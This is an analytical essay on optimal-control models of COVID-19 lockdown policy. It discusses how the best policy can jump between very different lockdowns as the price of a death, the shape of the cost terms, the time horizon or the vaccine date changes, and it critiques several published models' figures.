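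| Share still susceptible | Severity needed | Cost per head per day |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (the starting point) | 0.68 | £6.21 |
| 64% | 0.58 | £3.88 |
| 44% | 0.39 | £1.19 |

Letting the first 20% of the population catch the virus reduces the daily cost per person by £2.33, and letting the next 20% catch it reduces that cost by another £2.68. About 134,000 people die in each group, because 1% of infected people die. Over two years, the saving is therefore £850,000 per death in the first group and £979,000 per death in the second.

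A planner who prices a death at £880,000 would reject the first group of infections on its own, but would accept both groups together because they save an average of £915,000 per death. Accepting only the first group is therefore worse than accepting both or neither.

The second group saves more because the lockdown severity needed depends on one divided by the susceptible share, which changes faster as that share shrinks. Under the cost formula, easing a strict lockdown saves more than easing a mild one, which works in the opposite direction, but the effect of immunity is stronger over this range. Once fewer than 44% of people are susceptible, there is little left to save, and the frontier curves towards the origin again.

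This calculation treats the infections as if they all happened on the first day, and it leaves out the cost of illness. The paper's appendix sets that cost at £1,000 for each day someone is infectious, but the published runs must have used a lower figure. In the £850,000 run, about 40% of the population is infectious for a week each, so illness would cost £2,800 per head of population, more than the run's total economic cost.

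If immunity causes the dent, a vaccine should shrink it, because people can then become immune without anyone dying. When Maciejowski and colleagues added vaccination, the dent shrank or disappeared. At £2 million per death, vaccinating half the population reduced the economic cost from £4,630 to £1,588 per person, because the planner could lift restrictions once enough people were immune. Britain was already vaccinating in January 2021, so the jump describes the choice the country would have faced without a vaccine, which is closer to its position in 2020.

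### The published switch is in the wrong place

Maciejowski and colleagues report the minimum total cost of each run as well as the deaths. The total is £5,316 per person when a death is priced at £850,000 and £5,077 when it is priced at £870,000. These cannot both be minima, because the policy chosen at £870,000 would lead to the same deaths and economic cost if the price were £850,000. Its total would then be below £5,077, so the minimum at £850,000 must be too.

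The calculation that follows is not in their paper. It needs the size of the population, which they do not state, but subtracting the economic cost from the total and comparing the remainder with the number of deaths gives 66.8 million in all three runs. At £850,000 per death, the totals per head are then:

no full lockdown: £1,857 + £850,000 × 271,832 / 66.8 million = £5,316

long full lockdown: £4,541 + £850,000 × 41,160 / 66.8 million = £5,065

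At a price of £850,000 per death, the long lockdown costs £251 less per person than the policy presented as optimal, or about £17 billion less for the whole country.

The lockdown costs an extra £2,684 per person, or £179 billion in total, and prevents 230,672 deaths, so the two outcomes break even at £777,000 per death. Maciejowski and colleagues put the switch higher, at about £860,000. The true break-even price is probably a little above £777,000, because adjusting the milder policy to the lower price could improve it slightly, whereas the long lockdown barely changes with the price. It should still be below £850,000.

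The most likely cause is the solver, the program that searches for the best schedule. It divides the two years into 146 five-day periods and adjusts the severity in each until no small change lowers the total. The resulting schedule is a local optimum, which means it is better than similar schedules, but a completely different one may be better still. Maciejowski and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is non-convex, so it can have several local optima. Starting the solver again from the long lockdown would have revealed the error. A misprint is possible but less likely, because the captions are so consistent about the population.

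The correction changes the price at which the jump occurs, but at around £800,000 per death the best policy still switches from one with hundreds of thousands of deaths to one with about 40,000. A government that priced a death at £850,000 and followed the published schedule would have accepted 231,000 deaths that were worth preventing at that price. The outcome of that run lies inside the dent, where optimizing the objective should never lead.

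### Two best policies at once

*Mortality containment vs. Economics Opening* (Aspri, Beretta and colleagues, 2020) models a planner who imposes a single lockdown from day 85 to day 460 of the epidemic and chooses only how open society will be during it, with 100% meaning no restrictions. A graph of total cost against the level of opening has two low points, at 84% and 100%, with higher costs between them.

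At a low price of a death, the first valley is deeper and the planner does nothing. As the price rises, the second valley deepens relative to the first, and the two are level at about 7,833 days of output per head, or roughly 21 years. Just above that price, the planner switches from no lockdown to one lasting more than a year. *Mortality containment vs. economics opening* does not give the number of deaths for an opening level of 84%, but in similar runs a level of 87% reduces deaths by 38% and costs 11% of a year's GDP, and a level of 77% reduces them by 75% and costs 19%.

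In economics, a Skiba point is a point where quite different policies are equally good. *How long should the COVID-19 lockdown continue?* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2020) describes a particularly stark example. In its model, a planner decides when to start and end a single lockdown, which keeps three-quarters of workers at home and reduces the reproduction number from 2.5 to 0.8. A vaccine arrives after a year, and until then anyone who needs intensive care when the wards are full is assumed to die.

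When a death costs 21,716 days of GDP per head, or about 59 years, the planner has two equally good lockdowns to choose from. The costs here are in days of normal national output:

| | Flattening the curve | Near-eradication |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Day 53 to day 96 | Day 4 to day 291 |
| Cost of deaths | 206.8 | 38.0 |
| Output lost before the vaccine | 31.9 | 177.9 |
| Output lost afterwards | 5.9 | 28.7 |
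| Total | 244.6 | 244.6 |

Dividing the total cost of deaths by the price of a single death shows that 0.95% of the population dies under the short lockdown and 0.17% under the long one. In a country the size of the United States, that is 3.1 million deaths compared with about 580,000. The planner is indifferent between the two lockdowns because the long one destroys nearly half a year's output. Having no lockdown costs 275.2 days of output, so even the best policy removes only a ninth of the harm as the objective measures it.

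The best policy can also jump without any change in the price of a death. Caulkins and colleagues fixed the day on which the lockdown starts and let the planner choose only when to end it. A lockdown that starts on day 44 can end equally well on day 87 or day 222. The longer lockdown is better if it starts a little earlier, and the shorter one is better if it starts a little later. By day 84 it is best not to lock down at all. Delay lets the virus spread so widely that near-eradication becomes too expensive. Two governments with identical values could therefore rightly choose very different lockdowns because one acted a week later. Cianfanelli and colleagues found a similar transition when they lengthened the horizon.

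Caulkins and colleagues also found a triple Skiba point, where three policies are equally good. It occurs when a death costs 92 years of GDP per head and a lockdown can reduce the reproduction number no lower than 1.17. The planner can lock down immediately, lock down from about day 24 until shortly before the vaccine arrives, or lock down for ten weeks starting on day 48. The first two policies are fairly similar, so the practical choice is still between a long lockdown and a short one.

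### When partial lockdowns are allowed

One objection to these examples is that the models allowed few compromises, because a lockdown had to be either on or off, or had to stay at the same level for a year regardless of events.

*The optimal lockdown intensity for COVID-19* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2021) lets the planner vary the strictness continuously and lock down more than once. Several features of the model discourage extremes. Changing the level of employment is costly, especially when businesses reopen, and people comply less as they tire of a long lockdown. Even so, a small change in the weight on health can make the best policy jump between four broad strategies, which range from brief lockdowns that somewhat lower the peak to sustained ones that keep hospitals from overflowing. At various times the best unemployment rate can be low, medium or high, but nowhere in between.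 Some diagrams contain several triple Skiba points, where three different strategies are equally good.

So the on-off lockdown did not create the jumps in the earlier paper, although it may have made them larger.

Pisaneschi and colleagues also let the strictness vary, in a model of Italy's first wave with limited hospital capacity. Their planner puts a weight between zero and one on economic and social costs and the rest on health costs. When 70% of people comply, the best policy changes character at five weights:

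| Weight on economic and social costs | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | Elimination |
| 0.37 to 0.46 | Suppression |
| 0.46 to 0.49 | Mitigation that keeps hospitals within capacity |
| 0.49 to 0.61 | Mitigation in two waves, with hospitals overwhelmed |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | One late and increasingly mild intervention |
| Above 0.80 | No intervention |

Only the first of these changes is called the "razor-blade" effect, because the switch from elimination to suppression is almost sudden. Even there, health costs start to climb quickly rather than jump, so the label may overstate the change in outcome. A nearly straight stretch of the frontier would produce this pattern. The line touches the frontier at one point for each price, but tilting the line slightly moves that point a long way.

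Unlike the planner in the British model, this one sometimes chooses a compromise. Under that policy, shown in the third row of the table, many people become immune and the hospitals cope. But it is best only when the ratio of the weight on health to the weight on other costs is between 1.04 and 1.17. Those two values differ by only 13%, and nobody knows the right ratio that precisely.

Across the table, the ratio falls from 1.7, where elimination stops being best, to 0.25, where doing nothing becomes best. Economists' methods for valuing the same deaths can differ by as much as this slightly less than sevenfold change. Choosing between QALYs and a single VSL could therefore switch the best policy between elimination and doing nothing.

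### Why the total cost does not jump

For any fixed schedule of restrictions, the total cost is a straight line in the price of a death, p:

total cost = economic cost + p × deaths

If we plot a policy's total cost against the price of a death, the slope of the line is the number of deaths. The milder British policy has a low economic cost but a steep line, because it leads to 272,000 deaths. The long lockdown has a higher economic cost, but its line rises more slowly because it leads to fewer deaths. The planner chooses the policy with the lower total cost, which is the milder policy below £777,000 and the long lockdown above it. The two total costs are equal at £777,000, so the minimum cost doesn't jump there. Its slope changes abruptly, however, so the number of deaths jumps when the planner switches policies.

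The cost of choosing the wrong policy is the difference in deaths multiplied by the gap between the right price of a death and the crossing. If the right price is £10,000 above the crossing and the government chooses the milder policy, the mistake costs £10,000 × 231,000, or £2.3 billion. That is about £35 a head, compared with a total of roughly £5,000. The planner is therefore nearly indifferent between the two policies, although they differ by 231,000 deaths.

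Caulkins and colleagues conclude that two people who agree about the disease and the economy may still put modestly different prices on a death. If those prices lie on either side of a Skiba point, one person will favour a long lockdown and the other a short one. In their later paper, they add that people who prefer sharply different policies need not disagree sharply about anything else, and they recommend humility and generosity towards opponents.

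This is right near a crossing, and it applies to facts as well as values, since the crossing moves when the inputs change. One of the least certain inputs in the 2020 paper was the share of infections that cause symptoms. Estimates ranged from 12% to 60%, so two careful people could easily have chosen different figures.

It is less convincing as an account of the actual dispute in Britain. The prices in use were the Treasury's £2 million and the £200,000 to £300,000 implied by QALYs, both far from £777,000. At £2 million a death, the milder policy is worse by £282 billion, or £4,200 a head. At £250,000, the long lockdown is worse by £122 billion, or £1,800 a head. Given their own price, people on each side had good reason to think the other side's policy would be a very costly mistake. Their prices differed by a factor of about eight, so the disagreement was real and not exaggerated by the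 model.

Splitting the difference is a bad way to settle a dispute that arises close to a crossing. Politicians who want six months of lockdown and politicians who want six weeks may agree on three months, which can easily fall inside the dent. Both groups would then do better by their own measure if one of them gave way completely. An evenly divided cabinet has a strong incentive to compromise, so this may be the most useful practical lesson of the dented frontier.

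Only the planner is nearly indifferent between the two policies. Those who would die under one and those who would lose their jobs under the other are mostly different people, and neither group has reason to see the policies as equivalent.

### A ceiling on deaths

Maciejowski and colleagues were uneasy that so much could depend on a number as uncertain as the value of a life. They proposed replacing the price of a death with a limit on deaths. The government would decide how many deaths are socially acceptable, and the planner would find the cheapest way to stay within that limit. They credited the idea to Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, who had questioned the use of the value of life to guide policy in a Reith Lecture.

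A ceiling on deaths can select any point on the frontier, including the compromises in the dent that no price can select. If ministers lower the ceiling slightly, deaths fall slightly and the economic cost rises slightly. A very high or very low ceiling selects the same policies as some price would.

But ministers still have to choose a ceiling on deaths, and they have less evidence for that than for a price. Economists can study what people pay for safety, but no comparable evidence exists for an acceptable number of deaths in an epidemic. It is hard to see how a minister could defend a ceiling of 100,000 deaths instead of 80,000 without asking what it would cost to save the other 20,000 people, which brings back the question of price. It would be better to show ministers the whole frontier of deaths against cost and let them choose a point on it than to ask for a ceiling in advance, because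 they would see the cost of each option before committing themselves.

Once a policy keeps deaths within the ceiling, the planner also has no reason to prevent a further death, even if doing so would cost almost nothing. The method assumes perfect foresight. If the virus turns out to be more lethal than expected, a country could reach its ceiling with a year still to go, and no policy could then keep it within the limit.

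The schedule may also change abruptly even when deaths and costs change smoothly. Two very different lockdowns may lead to the same number of deaths at the same cost, and a slight change in the ceiling could then switch the planner from one to the other.

The compromises are also hard to justify. In the rough calculation above, reducing the share of the population that catches the virus from 40% to 20% costs £979,000 per death prevented, while reducing it from 20% to zero costs £850,000. A government that stopped at 20% would pay the higher amount per death to save the first 134,000 people but refuse to pay the lower amount to save the next 134,000.

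That would make sense only if the later deaths in a large epidemic were worse than the earlier ones. Some people do think so, since a country might cope with 134,000 deaths but find that 268,000 did lasting damage to its hospitals and to public trust. Anyone who believes this should reject the objective's fixed price per death, which counts the last death the same as the first. If the cost of deaths rises more than in proportion to their number, the straight lines on the chart become curves, and a curve that bends enough can reach into the dent.

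## Choosing the shape of the cost terms

A modeller can assume that the cost of a lockdown rises at a constant, increasing or decreasing rate as restrictions tighten. This choice of shape often determines whether the model can recommend a partial lockdown.

### One comparison a day

Suppose a lockdown of strictness u prevents a share u of transmission, so that new infections fall from βSI to (1 − u)βSI a day. The planner can choose any u between zero and some maximum, and each day at strictness u has a cost h(u). Each day's lockdown affects every later day, and there are far too many possible schedules to compare. Pontryagin's principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s, lets the planner compare values of u one day at a time instead. On the best schedule, each day's lockdown minimises that day's cost plus the cost of its effects on later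 days.

Two prices measure those later changes. The price p_I is the amount by which total future cost would rise if one more person were infected, and p_S is the amount by which it would rise if one more person were susceptible. Preventing an infection keeps one person susceptible instead of infected, so it lowers total future cost by p_I − p_S. This reduction accounts for the person's own risk of death and the infections they would have caused. It is small if they will probably catch the virus next month anyway.

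Without a lockdown, the day's infections would do harm worth

V = (p_I − p_S)βSI

A lockdown prevents a share u of this harm, so the planner picks the u that minimises

h(u) − uV

If the cost is linear, h(u) = cu, this becomes (c − V)u. Each extra unit of lockdown adds c to the cost and saves V, however strict the lockdown already is. The planner therefore follows a bang-bang policy, with no lockdown when V is below c and the maximum when V is above it. Control engineers call V the switching function.

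If the cost is quadratic, h(u) = cu²/2, the marginal cost of lockdown is cu, which rises as the lockdown tightens. The planner tightens the lockdown until cu equals V, so the best strictness is V/c, or the maximum if V/c exceeds it.

A concave cost rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each increase in restrictions adds less cost than the one before. If one increase is worth making, so are all the later ones, and the planner again chooses either no restrictions or the maximum.

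To compare the three shapes, suppose that the strictest lockdown prevents 80% of transmission and costs £8 per person per day under each. The linear cost is then 10u, the quadratic cost is 12.5u² and a suitable concave cost is 8√(u/0.8). Suppose also that preventing an infection is worth £5,000.

| Infections that day without a lockdown | V per head | Linear | Quadratic | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
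| 0.10% of the population | £5 | None | 20% | None |
| 0.18% | £9 | None | 36% | None |
| 0.22% | £11 | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.30% | £15 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.50% | £25 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The linear and concave planners behave identically here except when V is exactly £10. A half-strength lockdown then saves £4 per head. It also costs £4 if costs are linear, so it is as good as any other choice, but it costs £5.66 if they are concave, which makes it worse than no lockdown or a full one.

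V can stay exactly equal to c for weeks. During such a stretch, called a singular arc, a planner with linear lockdown costs may hold a partial lockdown at whatever level keeps V equal to c. *Optimal control of the transmission rate in compartmental epidemics* (Freddi, 2020) shows that singular arcs can occur when the cost of illness rises faster than the number of infections, and that infections fall during them. Singular arcs cannot occur if the cost of illness is also linear and even the strictest lockdown lets some transmission through. The planner then switches at most twice, a result that relies on early work by Kruse and Strack. The published version of that work, *Optimal Dynamic Control of an Epidemic* (Kruse and Strack, 2024), gives conditions under which the best policy tightens restrictions to a single peak and then eases them.

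Freddi illustrates these cases with a 360-day epidemic. Restrictions rose and fell continuously when the objective squared both infections and lockdown. When it squared only infections, the policy jumped between levels but included a singular arc, and when it squared neither, the policy was purely on-off. The weight on infections also changed from 1 to 30 to 2, partly to help the solver converge, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of squaring.

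A quadratic cost removes the on-off pattern within a schedule, but the planner can still jump between very different schedules. Several schedules can meet the condition that Pontryagin's principle sets for the best one, because V depends on what the planner will do later. If the plan is to suppress the virus until a vaccine arrives, an infection prevented today may never happen, so V is high and a strict lockdown is worthwhile. V is low if the plan is to let the virus spread, because most prevented infections will happen later anyway, and a strict lockdown is then not worthwhile. Maciejowski and colleagues used a cubic cost, which penalizes mild restrictions even less than a quadratic does, and their recommendation still jumped.

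### What each shape assumes

Under a quadratic cost, the first step of lockdown adds almost nothing to the total. In the example above, the planner therefore imposes some restrictions even when V is only 25p per head, and would keep doing so for as long as anyone was infected. The last step before the maximum adds twice as much as the average step.

This is partly reasonable, because a competent government starts with the closures that prevent the most infections for the least harm, and so shuts nightclubs long before food shops or power stations. But even closing nightclubs has a cost, especially for the people who work in them. A modeller could include this by adding a linear term, making the total cost, for example, 5u + 6.25u², which also comes to £8 at the maximum. The planner would then do nothing until V reached £5, tighten gradually after that and reach the maximum at £15.

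Few modellers seem to have chosen the quadratic by considering real closures, such as those of nightclubs. Saldaña, Camacho-Gutiérrez and Korobeinikov (2020) report in *Impact of a cost functional on the optimal control and the cost-effectiveness* that the vast majority of published work in medicine and biology squares the control. Modellers do this mainly because the best control then has an explicit formula, like V/c above, which makes the rest of the problem much easier to solve. The practice came from engineering, where the square of a control represents the energy it uses. Saldaña and colleagues find its biomedical meaning uncertain and sometimes dubious.

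A linear cost is easier to interpret. If everyone in lockdown loses the same output, confining twice as many people costs twice as much. But this cost is linear in the number of people confined, and the switching condition above needs a cost that is linear in transmission.

In the model of Alvarez and colleagues, lost output is proportional to the share of people in lockdown, L, but transmission is proportional to (1 − θL)². Calvia, Gozzi and colleagues later analysed the model mathematically and found that a partial lockdown is best whenever the rate of new infections lies between two thresholds. With the original paper's values, the upper threshold is 54% above the lower one. The thresholds differ because confining a few more people prevents less transmission when many are already at home. When 70% of people are in lockdown, the model's limit, confining a few more prevents only 65% as much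 transmission as when no one is. So the planner can ease a lockdown gradually even though its cost is linear.

The best evidence on actual lockdowns suggests that the cost is concave. VoxEU's *Protecting lives and livelihoods* summarises research on a large set of countries during the first seven months of the pandemic. A full lockdown reduced people's mobility by 25% within a week, but tightening the rules reduced mobility less when they were already strict. For instance, a stay-at-home order changes little if schools and businesses have already closed. Lockdowns also reduced infections only when they were strict enough. If each further tightening adds less cost and prevents more infections than the last, mild lockdowns achieve little relative to their cost, so the article favours short, strict lockdowns over long, mild ones.

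I would not put a concave cost into a model on this evidence alone, because mobility is an imperfect measure of harm. A stay-at-home order may be a heavy extra burden for someone who has already lost work and school, even though it hardly changes how far they travel. The data also cover only the restrictions governments tried, and no government shut down its power stations. The true cost may well flatten as ordinary life closes down and then climb steeply as essential services start to close. A planner using that cost would skip mild restrictions but could still stop short of the maximum.

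### When the shape matters

Saldaña and colleagues tested how much the shape of the cost term changes the answer. Their planner controls how quickly infected people receive treatment. They compared four treatment costs, two linear and two quadratic. In each pair, only one cost depended on the number of people infected. They then evaluated each of the four resulting plans with all four formulas.

In a simple epidemic model, plans designed for different cost formulas performed almost equally well. The differences were larger in a second model, which added vaccination and immunity that wears off. The best plan under a linear cost per person treated or vaccinated cost 2.03 million units. Under that same linear measure, the plan designed for a quadratic cost per person cost about 10% more, and the plans that ignored the number of people cost two and a half to three times as much. Saldaña and colleagues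 conclude that the power to which the control is raised matters much less than how costs depend on the number of people involved.

They stress that this holds only for cheap interventions, and some of theirs were very cheap. In the first model, 5,000 people are infected at the start and each costs 100 units a day, for a total of 500,000 units a day. When the treatment cost does not depend on the number infected, treating everyone at the maximum rate costs 10 units a day. With V so far above the cost, any shape leads to maximum treatment, as in the last row of the table above. Lockdowns are much more expensive. The near-eradication policy that Caulkins and colleagues studied cost more than 200 days of national output, several times the value they put on the deaths that still occurred.

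The finding about numbers is more useful for lockdowns. A treatment with a fixed cost per patient is as worthwhile for the last patient as for the first. A lockdown costs a city about the same whether ten people are infected or ten thousand, so it stops being worthwhile when infections are rare, although tracing and isolating the remaining cases may still be worthwhile. A model that makes the cost of lockdown proportional to the number of people infected would therefore keep the city closed for too long.

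Gubar, Policardo and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Optimal Lockdown Policies driven by Socioeconomic Costs*. They show that with concave costs, the best policy is full lockdown until some date and none afterwards. With convex costs, which rise at an increasing rate, the best policy adds a period of partial lockdown in between. They suggest that this explains why governments behaved so differently. On their account, Sweden and Finland had concave costs, so Sweden avoided lockdown and Finland locked down before its first death, while Italy, Spain and Britain had convex costs and hesitated.

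They do not estimate the shape of any country's costs, and their explanation is too flexible to be convincing. Concave costs are compatible with both full lockdown and none, so the explanation would have fitted Sweden and Finland just as well if the two had swapped policies. In the model, the control is the rate at which people enter quarantine, and nobody leaves. The objective includes a cost for moving people into quarantine but not for keeping them there, so a month in quarantine costs no more than a day. This does not undermine the argument about curvature, but it makes the model a poor guide to how long a lockdown should last.

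The two results are compatible. In the table above, all three shapes agree when V is at least £20 and disagree below that. Shape therefore matters little at the height of a severe epidemic and much more when a government is deciding whether to start a lockdown or how quickly to end one. It matters throughout if the government spends months holding infections steady, with the costs and benefits of restrictions nearly in balance.

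### Long lockdowns and frequent changes

All the formulas so far assign the same cost to the first day of a lockdown as to the hundredth. This is probably wrong, because firms can survive on their reserves for a while but then close permanently. In the 2020 model of Caulkins and colleagues, 17% of the jobs suspended by a six-month lockdown are lost at least until a vaccine arrives.

*Should the COVID-19 lockdown be relaxed or intensified in case a vaccine becomes available?* multiplies a quadratic lockdown cost by a factor that grows to about 4.5 after six months, which makes the best lockdown milder. In the original version, the planner tightens restrictions sharply once a vaccine is approved, because waiting has become more worthwhile. With rising costs, that jump almost disappears if approval comes after about four months. Modelers should measure the growth rate rather than assume it,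 since the one used here is only illustrative and costs could also fall as people learn to work from home.

Changing the rules also has a cost. Restaurants throw away food when they close and have to rehire when they reopen, and people lose track of rules that change every week. Suppose starting and later ending a lockdown costs £20 per head. In the linear example, a full lockdown gains £0.80 a day when V is £11, so recovering the £20 takes 25 days. When V is £15, it gains £4 a day and recovers the £20 in five days. A planner who has to pay this cost will not lock down when infections rise briefly to just above the threshold.

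Leaving out a charge for each change in restrictions can produce absurd advice, particularly with concave costs. Halving the strictness of the lockdown in the example costs £5.66 a day, but alternating daily between full lockdown and none costs £4 a day on average and prevents roughly the same share of infections. Switching twice as often would cost no more, so a planner who wants an intermediate level of transmission may have no best schedule, because the alternation can always be made faster. Freddi's proof that a best schedule exists avoids the problem by assuming that the lockdown cost is not concave. A charge for each change rules out endlessly faster switching directly, and changing restrictions does have a real cost.

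### The cost of illness

The simplest way to model the health cost is to count infections, or to assume that a fixed share of infected people die. Delaying an infection then does not in itself reduce this cost, and the planner's only reason to avoid a high peak is to reduce the overshoot.

Bliman and Duprez (2020), in *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?*, study an extreme case in which the planner can lock down for a limited time at no cost and wants only to minimise the number of people who ever catch the virus. The optimal policy is one uninterrupted lockdown at maximum strictness. With French data and a 60-day lockdown as strict as the real one, the optimal start date is 18 May 2020, a week after the real lockdown ended. This lockdown reduces the share of people ever infected from 93% to 70%, but almost 30% of the population, about twenty million people,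 are infected at the same time. Bliman and Duprez say that such a strategy would be unsustainable.

Two common ways to model hospital crowding behave quite differently. Alvarez and colleagues let the death rate rise steadily with the number infected. Caulkins and colleagues assume a fixed number of critical-care beds, which fill when about 0.76% of the population has symptoms at once. About 2.3% of people with symptoms need such a bed. Of those, 45% die with a bed and all die without one. The table gives the expected deaths from one more case.

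| Share of the population ill at once | Death rate rises steadily | Fixed number of beds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.05% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 5% | 2.3% |

The right-hand column counts only people with symptoms. When the death rate rises steadily, each new patient also makes care worse for everyone else, so lowering a very high peak saves many lives. With a fixed number of beds, the harm comes early and then levels off. Moving a case from the peak to a slightly quieter week saves nobody if the wards are full in both, so the planner has to bring infections down much further to save lives.

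The formula that Caulkins and colleagues published is less sharp than this. They replaced the sudden change at full capacity with a smooth curve and called it an extremely close approximation, but at the scale of their model it is not. Capacity is 0.000176 beds per head, and for an empty ward the curve gives an unmet need of

(1/5000) × ln(1 + e^(−5000 × 0.000176)) = 0.000069

or 39% of capacity. At the model's extra death rate of 6.11% a day, this adds deaths equal to 0.155% of the population over a year, even if nobody is ill.

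If they ran the formula as published, most of the deaths they attribute to near-eradication do not occur in the modelled epidemic. Without the artefact, the American death toll implied by their figures falls from about 580,000 to about 67,000 under near-eradication, and from 3.1 million to 2.6 million under flattening the curve. The lower figure for near-eradication is also more plausible, because at the model's fatality rate of 0.65%, 580,000 deaths would require more than a quarter of Americans to catch the virus under a policy that nearly eradicates it.

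The number of spurious deaths is the same under every policy, so the two lockdowns still tie. But the curve also assigns the first patient in an empty ward 29% of the extra risk of having no bed, which makes low levels of infection look more dangerous than they are and could affect the choice of policy.

Caulkins and colleagues had an ethical reason to make the extra deaths proportional to the number of patients without a bed. If the objective squared that number, the 100th patient turned away would count for more than the 50th, whereas a linear term counts them equally. This is a good argument for giving every death the same weight, but deaths could still rise faster than the number of patients without a bed. By the time the 100th patient is turned away, the staff may be so stretched that patients who do have beds start to die as well.

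Squaring the number of infections, as Freddi does in two of the three simulations, combines these questions. The formula doesn't show whether the square reflects more patients dying in crowded hospitals or a greater weight on later deaths. Squaring also gives early infections almost no weight, apart from the infections they lead to, because an extra infection when 0.1% of people are infected adds a hundredth as much to the cost term as one at 10%. It is better to calculate deaths first and weight them afterwards, so that doctors can check the death rate and ministers can decide the weight.

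## Setting the time horizon, the discount rate and the vaccine date

Besides the cost of a single day of lockdown, the planner needs to know how many days to count and how much weight to give the later ones. Both depend largely on when a vaccine is likely to end the epidemic.

### One year or three

Cianfanelli and colleagues ran their model with the same epidemic and the same price of a death, changing only the horizon. With a horizon of one year, the best policy was suppression. With three years, it was mitigation, and most of the population caught the virus. They found a similar switch when they fixed the price of a death at 20 years of output and gradually lengthened the horizon, and policies between the two were never optimal.

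The switch occurs because the cost of suppression grows for as long as the policy lasts, while the cost of mitigation stops growing once the population reaches herd immunity. In this model, holding infections level takes a 47% lockdown, which costs 173 days of normal national output a year. Cianfanelli and colleagues derive formulas for a mitigation policy that holds the infected share steady until herd immunity. If that share is 6%, the formulas give a loss of 55 days of output and the death of 1.3% of the population. If each death is counted as 30 years of lost output, the deaths cost another 146 days.

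| Horizon | Cost of suppression, in days of output | Cost of mitigation, in days of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 173 | 201 |
| 3 years | 518 | 201 |

The two policies cost the same at a horizon of about 14 months. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the cost of first driving infections down. It also assumes the price of 30 years. The caption for the published one-year and three-year runs gives a price of 1.5, which would be a day and a half of output in the paper's usual units. That figure is probably a misprint, because no lockdown would be worthwhile at that price.

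Over three years, giving up suppression after the first year would cost about 374 days, far more than mitigation from the start.

With an infinite horizon and no vaccine, permanent suppression has an infinite total cost, so the best policy must reach herd immunity, whatever finite cost the model assigns to a death. Cianfanelli and colleagues also found that beyond a certain length the horizon stops affecting the policy, because deaths and lockdowns add little to the total cost after herd immunity. They treat five years as a good approximation to an infinite horizon.

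Suppression can be right even for someone who takes a long view. A model that stops after one year and counts nothing afterwards gives the same result as one in which everyone receives a free, perfect vaccine on day 365. With an infinite horizon and no vaccine, suppression can only postpone most of the deaths. A modeller who chooses between these horizons is therefore forecasting whether and when a vaccine will arrive, even if the paper presents the choice as technical.

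The horizon also affects which simple rule a government should follow. Over one year, targeting the reproduction number and targeting the number of infected people both performed about as well as the optimal policy. Over three years, targeting the number of infected people was close to optimal and clearly better than targeting the reproduction number.

Other models show the same problem with a fixed horizon. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds that the economic cost of suppression grows in proportion to time, so a long enough horizon rules suppression out. In *Optimal control of COVID-19 infection rate considering social costs* (2020), the end date depends on the policy. Suppression finishes after 91 days and mitigation after 4,061, or about eleven years. A one-year horizon would cover all of the suppression policy but only 9% of the mitigation policy.

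As a partial counter-example, Caulkins and colleagues report that their 2020 model gave qualitatively similar results with horizons of 365 and 730 days. The same broad strategies can therefore appear at both horizons, but the price of a death at which the planner switches between them may still change. Their lockdown destroys about 60% of output while it lasts, so another year of near-eradication would lose roughly 220 more days of output. If the death tolls stayed the same, the price at which the long and short lockdowns are equally good would rise from 59 years of output per head to about 135.

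### When the vaccine date is known

*Optimal Epidemic Control* (Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt, 2023) proves that the best policy can jump when the date of a cure changes slightly. In the model, a planner chooses the level of economic activity as a percentage of its normal level. Activity spreads the virus, and each further cut does more harm than the last. A vaccine or cure arrives on a known date and ends the epidemic.

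The theorem assumes no discounting. The best level of activity is then constant until the cure arrives. In this model, the number of people infected by that date depends on the total contact beforehand, not on its timing. Spreading restrictions evenly therefore achieves any given reduction in infections with the least loss from reduced activity.

The jump is easy to reproduce because the planner chooses only one number. The table uses the paper's values for COVID-19 in the United States and gives costs in units roughly equal to a day of normal consumption.

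| Days until the cure | Best activity level under a strict lockdown | Cost of that lockdown | Cost of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 50% | 86 | 196 |
| 580 | 42% | 195 | 196 |
| 730 | 39% | 286 | 196 |

As the date of the cure moves further away, the planner at first tightens the lockdown, because infections have more time to grow. At about 580 days, the strict lockdown causes a greater total loss than the epidemic. The planner then drops almost all restrictions, and the share of people infected by the time of the cure jumps from about 14% to 88%. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt show the same jump at just under 600 days.

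Beyond the threshold, the planner may want an "inverse lockdown", which encourages people to be more active than they would choose to be. People who are afraid of infection stay at home, but if nearly everyone will catch the virus before the cure arrives, their caution mostly prolongs the epidemic.

The theorem does not give the threshold for a real epidemic. When Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt used an SIR model instead, the threshold was about 2,030 days, or five and a half years, and at that point infections jumped from 3% of the population to 78%.

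Bognanni, Hanley and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Economics and Epidemics*, using a model fitted to data from American counties. With a vaccine one year away, the best policy holds output just below 70% of normal for two to four months and then at around 80% for about eight months. The results are very similar with a vaccine six months or two years away. If it is more than four years away, the best policy is close to no intervention. People in this model avoid infection without being ordered to, so there is little overshoot for a lockdown to prevent.

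The wait for a vaccine can also change when a lockdown should happen. *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (Phelan and Toda, 2021) compares an expected wait of one year with one of 100 years. When the expected wait is one year, the planner restricts activity early. When it is 100 years, the planner first has people be more active than they would choose to be, then restricts them sharply in the middle and later stages, so that the epidemic barely passes the herd immunity threshold.

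### When the date is uncertain

No government in early 2020 knew when a vaccine would arrive. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing*, show how to include that uncertainty. Let C(t) be the probability that the vaccine has arrived by day t, and p(t) the probability density of its arriving on that day. The expected total is then

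expected cost = ∫ [ (1 − C(t)) × cost on day t + p(t) × cost remaining at vaccination ] dt

The daily costs of the epidemic count only if it is still going on, so the formula multiplies them by the probability that no vaccine has arrived. This probability falls over time and works like a discount factor. If the vaccine arrives at a constant rate ν, the factor is exp(−νt), the same form as ordinary discounting.

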